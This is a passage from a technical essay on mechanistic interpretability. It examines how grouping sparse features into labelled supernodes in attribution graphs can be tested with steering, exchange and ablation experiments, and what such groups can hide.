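| authors of books | 6.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| founders of companies | 23.5% | 25.8% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| painters' first names | 4.4% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

The choice of groups to steer matters more than the steering strength. Steering the input groups usually does harm, perhaps because they represent what the model has read rather than what it should say. In the paper's comparison of combinations for authors, steering the character, book and author groups together at the default strength worked 5.6% of the time. Leaving out the character group raised this to 66.7%.

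Part of the improvement comes from picking a different combination for each swap after seeing the results. Using the state and capital groups for every swap, at the default strength, succeeded 43.6% of the time. This rate better estimates what a researcher could achieve with a rule fixed in advance, although this combination was itself the best of seven.

The random sets had a strength search and three attempts per swap but no choice of combinations. The paper also gives two conflicting success rates for them on state capitals at the default strength, 0.2% in one table and 4.6% in another. Even at 4.6%, seven independent attempts would succeed at least once for only about 28% of swaps, compared with 69.8% for the groups. Extra attempts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they make the difference between 72.8% and 0.7% look more decisive than it is.

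The influence control raises a harder problem because it steers all its features together, while steering by labelled group can leave out the harmful input features. In an earlier version of the Dallas experiment, Birardi and Paulo applied the automatic groups' labels to the most influential features so that they could test the same seven combinations. For the top 200 features, the swap succeeded from 82% of the other states with the labels and 2% without them. For the top 21, the rates were 63% with the labels and 6% without.

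Birardi and Paulo consider the version without labels the fair one, because the control isn't supposed to use labels. But the comparison also shows that influential features can redirect the model quite well once someone has sorted them. The groups' advantage over the influence control is therefore stronger evidence that the labels divide features usefully than that the groups contain better features.

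### Human groups and weak members

The same Dallas experiment compared automatic groups with human ones. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, a difference too small to matter. When they shuffled the labels on the human groups but kept the same search, none of the 49 swaps worked. This is further evidence that many attempts alone aren't enough, although the shuffled version strengthened slightly fewer features per attempt.

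The two methods differed only in which Texas, Dallas and Austin features they strengthened. The features to weaken always came from the automatic method, because no human-made groups existed for the other 49 states.

The automatic grouping contained 458 features, and the human one contained 21. A typical attempt strengthened about 97 features with the automatic grouping but only four with the human one. If four features can produce nearly the same effect, most of the other members aren't needed for it. They may still belong to the group by another standard, such as what they respond to, but the swaps don't provide evidence for including them.

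Another experiment had the opposite result. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name Mark Zuckerberg as the founder of other companies, using only the most influential of the 67 features they would normally strengthen. Every attempt with one, three, five or ten features failed, at strengths of 20, 50, 100 and 200. Only the full set of 67 ever succeeded. The weaker members seem to matter together, as in the running example. The number of features the effect needs is unknown, because the experiment didn't try sets of between 10 and 67 features, or strengths below 20, where many of the successful state-capital swaps occurred.

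### New prompts and rival partitions

Whether a group carries over to new prompts depends on what has to stay the same. Birardi and Paulo developed their method on state capitals and applied it unchanged to three other domains, with mixed success. All four domains involve two-step factual questions in English, and applying the English rules to a French prompt produced incoherent results.

The member features carry over less well. For pairs of entities in the same domain, such as two states, the average overlap in features ranged from 29% for paintings to 47% for states, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. Some difference is desirable, because a prompt about Oakland should have California features where the Dallas prompt has Texas ones.

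Birardi and Paulo therefore also checked whether each shared feature kept its role:

| Domain | Same group | Changed group sensibly | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| state capitals | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| authors of books | 48% | 13% | 40% |
| founders of companies | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| painters' first names | 71% | 10% | 19% |

A sensible change would be from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". The high rate of inconsistency for books may partly come from how the method matches characters' names. Books also had the highest swapping success rate in the main results, which shows that successful swapping doesn't guarantee stable membership.

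A stricter test would be to choose a group's members and their weights using one set of prompts, then use that fixed group to predict the effects of interventions on another set. If the features are regrouped for each prompt, the groups can change to fit it, so the result tests the grouping method rather than any particular group.

Researchers have less often compared a grouping with alternatives. Birardi and Paulo did not compare their groups with those from other algorithms because the field has no standard baseline. When they clustered the same activation summaries without their rules, three clustering methods gave 8, 10 and 13 as the best number of clusters, compared with their four roles. So the four roles are a coarse version of a more detailed pattern, but nobody knows whether the finer partitions would have led to more successful swaps.

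A grouping isn't necessarily wrong just because another does equally well. In the running example, a single group of seven features predicts the score of "Austin" perfectly, as does splitting them into groups of four and three and adding the two totals. Both partitions give the same predictions for every experiment that measures this score, but the single group needs only one number instead of two.

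Partitions can also conflict in ways that no experiment can resolve. Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well if each can be translated into the other. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear models and asks how far simplicity or the ability to intervene can help us choose between such sets.

Suppose two features have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. A researcher could instead describe them by their sum, $a_1 + a_2$, and their difference, $a_1 - a_2$, without losing information. If a later node depends only on the sum, this description is simpler because it needs one arrow instead of two. But if one later node depends only on $a_1$ and another only on $a_2$, the original description is simpler. A researcher can therefore use simplicity to choose between the descriptions only after deciding which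 effects to explain.

### Ablating neurons by type

An earlier study of arithmetic, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), used a different kind of control. It examined four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for the model to calculate correctly. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Each such neuron slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they produce it.

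Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types of heuristic, such as "the result is in this range" or "the first number is in this range". An algorithm compared the prompts that activated a neuron most with the prompts that fit a heuristic, and assigned the neuron to that type if the overlap was above 0.6. For neurons that responded to both numbers, the algorithm first multiplied the neuron's activation by how strongly it promoted the correct result, so that the match reflected the neuron's effect as well as its activity. The algorithm found at least one type for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

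They then ablated the neurons for one heuristic at a time and measured the model's accuracy on two sets of 100 prompts that it had originally answered correctly, one set where the heuristic applied and one where it didn't. If the neurons for results between 150 and 180 work as a unit, removing them should reduce accuracy more on problems like 226 − 68, whose result is 158, than on subtractions whose result is 40. Comparing the two sets helps distinguish this specific effect from a general loss of arithmetic ability, without having to ablate random neurons as a control.

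Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the combination of heuristics accounts for most of the models' accuracy. Their ablation is a limited test of the grouping, though, because a neuron can belong to several heuristic types, so removing one type also removes part of another. This violates Woodward's requirement that experimenters be able to change variables independently. Removing every neuron of a type also can't show whether the neurons are interchangeable or whether a few of them produce the whole effect.

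### Keeping the total fixed

The usual experiments are weakest at testing whether a group's members are interchangeable. Anthropic's researchers describe their own validation by supernode as "very coarse". Scaling every member by the same factor can't reveal differences between the members, so a group of unrelated features would pass this test as easily as seven copies of one feature.

*But where do the variables of my causal model come from* draws on work by Rubenstein and colleagues to require that a group's value have the same effects however that value comes about. This requirement suggests a stronger test, in which a researcher raises one member and lowers another so that the group's total stays fixed. If the members are interchangeable, nothing downstream should change. This test is inferred from the theory, not taken from the supernode studies above.

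Let $G = g_1a_1 + \dots + g_na_n$ be the group's total, where $g_i$ is the weight of member $i$ on some reference node, such as the score of "Austin". For two members with positive weights, the researcher raises $a_1$ by $d/g_1$ and lowers $a_2$ by $d/g_2$. This leaves $G$ unchanged. In the frozen graph, the direct input to another node $t$ changes by

$d\left(\dfrac{w_{t1}}{g_1} - \dfrac{w_{t2}}{g_2}\right)$,

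which is zero for every node only if the two members' outgoing weights are proportional, the condition derived earlier for treating a group as one variable.

The table compares the two kinds of experiment on the two groups from that derivation. The exchange lowers the first member by 1 and raises the second by 0.5.

| Weights of the two members | Intervention | Activations | Effect on first node | Effect on second node |
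|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (4, 2) | none | (3, 0.5) | 8 | 4 |
| (2, 1) and (4, 2) | halve both | (1.5, 0.25) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 1) and (4, 2) | exchange | (2, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| (2, 1) and (4, −2) | none | (3, 0.5) | 8 | 2 |
| (2, 1) and (4, −2) | halve both | (1.5, 0.25) | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 1) and (4, −2) | exchange | (2, 1) | 8 | 0 |

Halving both members halves every effect in both groups, so it can't distinguish the groups. The exchange can, because it doesn't change the second node in the first group but removes the whole effect on that node in the second group.

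In the frozen graph, a group of seven features needs only six exchanges, each between feature 1 and one of the others, because any other exchange is a combination of these. But the weights already determine the results of exchanges in this graph, so the test is informative only in the original model, where attention and normalisation can change in response. In that model, the result may depend on the size of the exchange and its starting point.

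Several details would affect how useful the test is:

- The researcher should measure scores and the activations of later groups as well as the answer. In the running example, "Austin" leads by 3.5, so even a large side effect might not change the answer. It would help to lower the group's total close to the rival's score first and then make the exchange.
- No member should go below zero, because the model would never produce such a state by itself.
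- A small exchange will have a small effect even in a bad group. The researcher should therefore compare it with raising both members by the same amounts. In the second group above, the exchange changes the two nodes by (0, −2), while raising both members changes them by (4, 0), so the exchange has half the effect. In the first group, it has none.
- Exchanges between a member and a feature outside the group provide a control. If these have no more effect than exchanges within the group, the boundary between them has no support.

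Birardi and Paulo's swaps don't show whether a group would pass the exchange test, because they multiply every feature they strengthen in a swap by the same factor. A group could redirect the model perfectly and still fail the test. It would be useful for steering, but its total alone wouldn't be enough to predict its effect. The researcher could split the group or describe it with more than one number.

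### When the map does the work

All these tests assume that a group's value is a simple function of its members, such as a weighted sum. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without that restriction. It studies causal abstractions in which a reversible map converts each layer's activations into new coordinates, and each coarse variable depends on its own set of these coordinates. To intervene, a researcher applies the map, changes some of the coordinates, and then applies the inverse map.

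Researchers usually require the map to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter and colleagues prove that any neural network can match any algorithm perfectly if any map is allowed, under fairly weak assumptions. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs lead to different internal states and that some internal state produces each possible output.

For example, a network with random weights contains no information about which state Dallas is in. But if the word "Dallas" leaves a distinctive pattern in its activations, a complicated enough map from activations to coordinates could recognize the pattern, look up "Texas" and store that as a coordinate. The researcher would find a "Texas" variable, but the fact that Dallas is in Texas would be stored in the map, not in the network.

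Sutter and colleagues found this problem in practice too. They measured interchange-intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's when a coarse variable is set to the value it would have had on a different input. In the indirect object identification task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on this task. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task.

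One way to avoid this problem is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable if models store information linearly, but the days of the week and the number helix suggest that they don't always. The dilemma in the paper's title is that allowing only linear maps may miss real variables, while allowing any map will find variables that aren't there.

Another reply is to prefer the simplest map that fits. The paper gives this some support, because the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the Pythia models trained. If a simple map works on a trained model and not on an untrained one, training has probably made the variable easier to read. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

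Baselines can help with that question, but they don't settle it. A researcher can apply the same method, with the same freedom to search, to a network with random weights or to an algorithm the model clearly doesn't use. A good fit is evidence for a coarse model only if these baselines fit worse. Birardi and Paulo make a similar point about labels, citing Heap and colleagues' finding that features from random and trained transformers can receive similar interpretability scores. Testing on new inputs also helps, but it can't rule out every artificial map, because the theorem allows maps that fit all inputs.

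Supernodes are less exposed to this problem than the maps in the theorem, because a sum of the activations of 21 named features cannot contain a hidden table of cities and states. But researchers still have some freedom in choosing the dictionary, the members, the layers and the steering strength. Each choice gives them another chance to find a group that seems to work, so a fair control must allow the same number of chances.

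## What a group hides

Replacing several features with one labelled box discards information, even when the group passes every test described so far. Some of the loss occurs because a diagram shows only the sum of the members' contributions. The rest comes from labels, steering experiments, and parts of the computation that never appear in any group.

### Different groups with similar totals

The table compares four invented groups by what their members add to the score of "Austin".

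| Group | Members' contributions | Net | Total ignoring signs | Largest member's share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal members | seven of 1 | 7 | 7 | 14% |
| one strong member | 6.1, 0.3, 0.2 and four of 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 87% |
| surplus members | four of 1.75 and three of 0 | 7 | 7 | 25% |
| opposed members | 5, 4 and −6 | 3 | 15 | 40% |

The group with opposed members looks the weakest in a diagram, although each member contributes at least 4 in one direction or the other. Suppose the rest of the network adds 4 to the score for "Austin", bringing it to 7, and the rival scores 3.5. "Austin" still wins if we remove the whole group, which leaves 4, but loses if we remove only the member that contributes 5, which leaves 2. Here a member passes the but-for test and the group fails it, which is the reverse of the running example.

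The cancellation happens when researchers add up the edges to draw the diagram. Pruning comes earlier and would keep all three members, because it ignores the signs of edges. Cancellation can also happen in the target group. If a source group raises one member of a target group by 2 and lowers another by 2, and both members get all their input from outside their own group, the edge between the groups is 0.

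Grouping by hand and ADAG's clustering both tend to separate contributors with opposite effects. But ADAG compares only effects on the output, so contributors in the same group can still have opposite effects on an intermediate feature.

The group with one strong member has the same diagram as the group with equal members, and multiplying all activations by −1 lowers the score to −7 in both. But in the first group, removing the strongest member alone makes the rival win, while removing the other six leaves "Austin" at 6.1. A reader who sees one box will credit all seven features with an effect that comes almost entirely from one. An explanation that used only that feature would be simpler and easier to test.

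Surplus members are hard to notice because steering the group gives the same result with or without them. Removing members one at a time and watching the answer doesn't reveal them, since no single removal changes the answer even in the group with equal members, where every feature contributes. Surplus members can be identified by watching the score instead, which changes slightly when a weak member is removed but stays the same when a surplus one is. In the Dallas swaps, 21 hand-picked features did nearly as well as 458 automatically grouped ones, so real groups may contain many members that a given effect doesn't need.

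A feature in the group that contributes nothing to "Austin" may still be important on another prompt, where suppressing the group would have side effects that the original experiment gave no reason to expect.

### One label for several roles

When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from ordinary text, they mistook a "_6 + _9" lookup feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. This was an easy mistake because the numbers that follow such texts do end in 5. But ten of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and the lookup feature covers at most two of them. A group that merged the two kinds of feature would hide this difference and the intermediate step the model needs.

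Ameisen and colleagues caught this error because they could check every case of addition, but nobody can list every possible harmful request. They suspect that labels such as "harmful request", "unknown entity" and "notions of largeness" merge features that do different jobs at different depths of the network. Their experience with addition makes this conjecture plausible.

A dictionary can merge roles before anyone groups its features. On the prompt about Copenhagen's country, the graph from separate transcoders for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain of Copenhagen features into the first layer, and its graph no longer shows this mutual reinforcement. If the reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the simpler graph misdescribes that model.

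Automatic labels did much worse on addition. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model sort the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. About 65% of the names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, and 29% referred to generic number output. Only 12, fewer than 1%, described a step of arithmetic. For 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, for example, the names included "plus signs" and "year digits", but none referred to carrying, estimating the size of the sum or looking up a pair of digits.

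Yet on 20 of the arithmetic graphs, the groups scored well above chance in feature detection (87%) and text detection (70%), the tests that Patel and colleagues also used to compare automatic groups with human ones. They conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the mechanism. The best evidence for separate last-digit and size pathways comes from Anthropic's models. Gemma predicts its answer one digit at a time and may not add in quite the same way, but "plus signs" would be a poor description of any method of addition.

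### Mixed and changing members

The "Michael Jordan" group includes the feature that is more active on "synergy". Including it is defensible on the original prompt, but the group's label can be misleading on other text. If a developer monitored the group's total activation to find texts about Jordan, business writing could trigger it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the group in one place as "Michael Jordan and other celebrities", which is more accurate but harder to fit in a diagram.

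A label can also refer to different features on different prompts. Suppose seven features promote "during" and any four of them are active on a given prompt. Two prompts might then share only one active feature. If a researcher suppressed a "say 'during'" group on both, six of the seven features would be suppressed in only one of the two experiments. If the results matched, the researcher could mistakenly believe that the experiment had been repeated on the same cause. Ameisen and colleagues note that such changes in which features are active make it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalizes.

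Absorption adds to the difficulty, because the feature that carries a concept on one prompt may have a label that doesn't mention the concept.

### Labels that fit only some texts

A consistent set of example texts can make a label look more reliable than it is. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Its top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

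Any one collection would have supported a confident label. To see how often this happened, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| most activating for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| most activating for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| chosen at random | 4 of 29 |

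On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, even though there is no reason to think they are meaningful. These directions combine many neurons, so combining units doesn't remove the problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to have similar meanings. The sentences farthest along any direction are often close together, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction represents what they share. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. Some directions were consistently related to particular words. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections. Within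 any one collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs. The practical advice is to test a label on several kinds of text.

A later paper, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), argues that the illusion may not affect its results. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token and should therefore behave more consistently than neurons in general, and it takes its examples from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came from only one kind of context.

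By the same reasoning, late features that promote a word are somewhat less likely to be mislabeled than the abstract features in the middle layers, whose labels depend more on example texts. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the risk by viewing texts from several collections, including some that activate a feature only weakly. Patel and colleagues' method uses five texts per feature, which leaves more room for error.

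### Interventions that open a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a part of the network that the model wasn't using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden units $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$, which equals $x$.

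The first unit carries the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third alone determines the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and replaces part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a run on the input 5.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
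| input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| input 1, with the third unit copied from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| input 1, with the sum of the first two units copied from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. The sum of the first two units is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other. Raising the sum by 4 in equal parts adds 2 to each unit. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns it into output. This gives exactly the same result as copying the third unit, although the first two units contribute nothing in ordinary runs.

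Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They searched the activations of one MLP layer for a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. Copying the activation along this direction from a sentence with the opposite order cut the correct name's average lead in score by 46.7%. But copying the layer's entire activation slightly increased the lead, which suggests that the layer didn't normally carry this information. When they deleted the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%.

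A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Intervening on it removed 140.7% of the lead, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and still removed 127.5% after the corresponding deletion. So the problem doesn't affect every intervention of this kind. Makelov and colleagues think the problem may also explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

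Whether "illusion" is the right word depends partly on how one divides up the network. In the small example, the hidden state can also be described by the sum and the difference of the first two units. On the input 1, the sum contributes +1 to the output and the difference contributes −1, so they cancel. The intervention breaks this cancellation by raising the sum's contribution to +5 without changing the difference's. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is artificial in the small network, but they find it implausible that so many MLP layers in real models contain pairs of directions that cancel exactly. Under either description, a successful intervention doesn't show that the layer affected the original answer.

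Steering a supernode is less prone to this problem because researchers take its directions from a dictionary instead of searching for the direction that changes the output most. But they often use large multipliers, which may activate features that were inactive in the original run. This is another reason to distrust effects that appear only with large multipliers.

### What no group contains

Some of the computation is missing before grouping starts. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, and this unexplained part enters a graph as error nodes. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled request to write a program that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph contains the features for refusing but not what activated them. A "refusal" group would be accurate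 but would explain very little. In the joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes in many cases prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer through features that promote the name. In the mechanism known from simpler models, attention goes to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph doesn't show this reason, and relabelling or splitting the "Sally" group can't recover it.

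Inactive features are the easiest to overlook. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features that promote declining to answer. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but a graph of active features omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Finding such features without a good guess about where to look is still an open problem, as is identifying which suppressive edges mattered.

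Researchers also leave things out of their diagrams on purpose. Diagrams of addition often omit features that recognise a mathematics problem, which are necessary but uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams account for. The completeness scores they report are for the underlying graph, which usually contains much more than the diagram.

### The case for coarse description

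Despite these losses, reading the ungrouped graph is impractical. At one minute per node, 300 nodes would take five hours, and tens of thousands of edges would remain. Ameisen and colleagues also argue that a single feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to a component of the mechanism, so treating each feature as a separate cause can mislead as much as merging them. Even loose groups have helped researchers make correct predictions, for example that a model computes the last digit of a sum separately from its approximate size.

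The best defence of a coarse diagram is therefore that readers can check it against the details. Most of the losses have a fairly direct remedy:

| What a group may hide | What researchers could report |
|---|---|
| opposed members | each important edge as a net value and as a total ignoring signs |
| one strong member | that member's share, and the effect of steering it alone |
| surplus members | a small subset that reproduces the group's effect |
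| merged roles | each member's own inputs and outputs, and cases where the label predicts activity but the feature is silent |
| mixed members | the unrelated texts that activate each member most |
| changing membership | a member list for every prompt, with the overlap between prompts |
| a label that fits only some texts | examples from several collections, at weak and strong activations |
| a dormant pathway | effects at ordinary activation levels, and changes in the groups along the expected path |
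| missing components | the share of influence that passes through error nodes and undrawn features, and a comparison with a prompt that gets a different answer |

Net values, shares and member lists come directly from the graph. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is much harder, because a group of 21 features has about two million subsets. A faster method is to add members in order of their contribution until the effect appears, but this can miss a smaller set whose members work well together.
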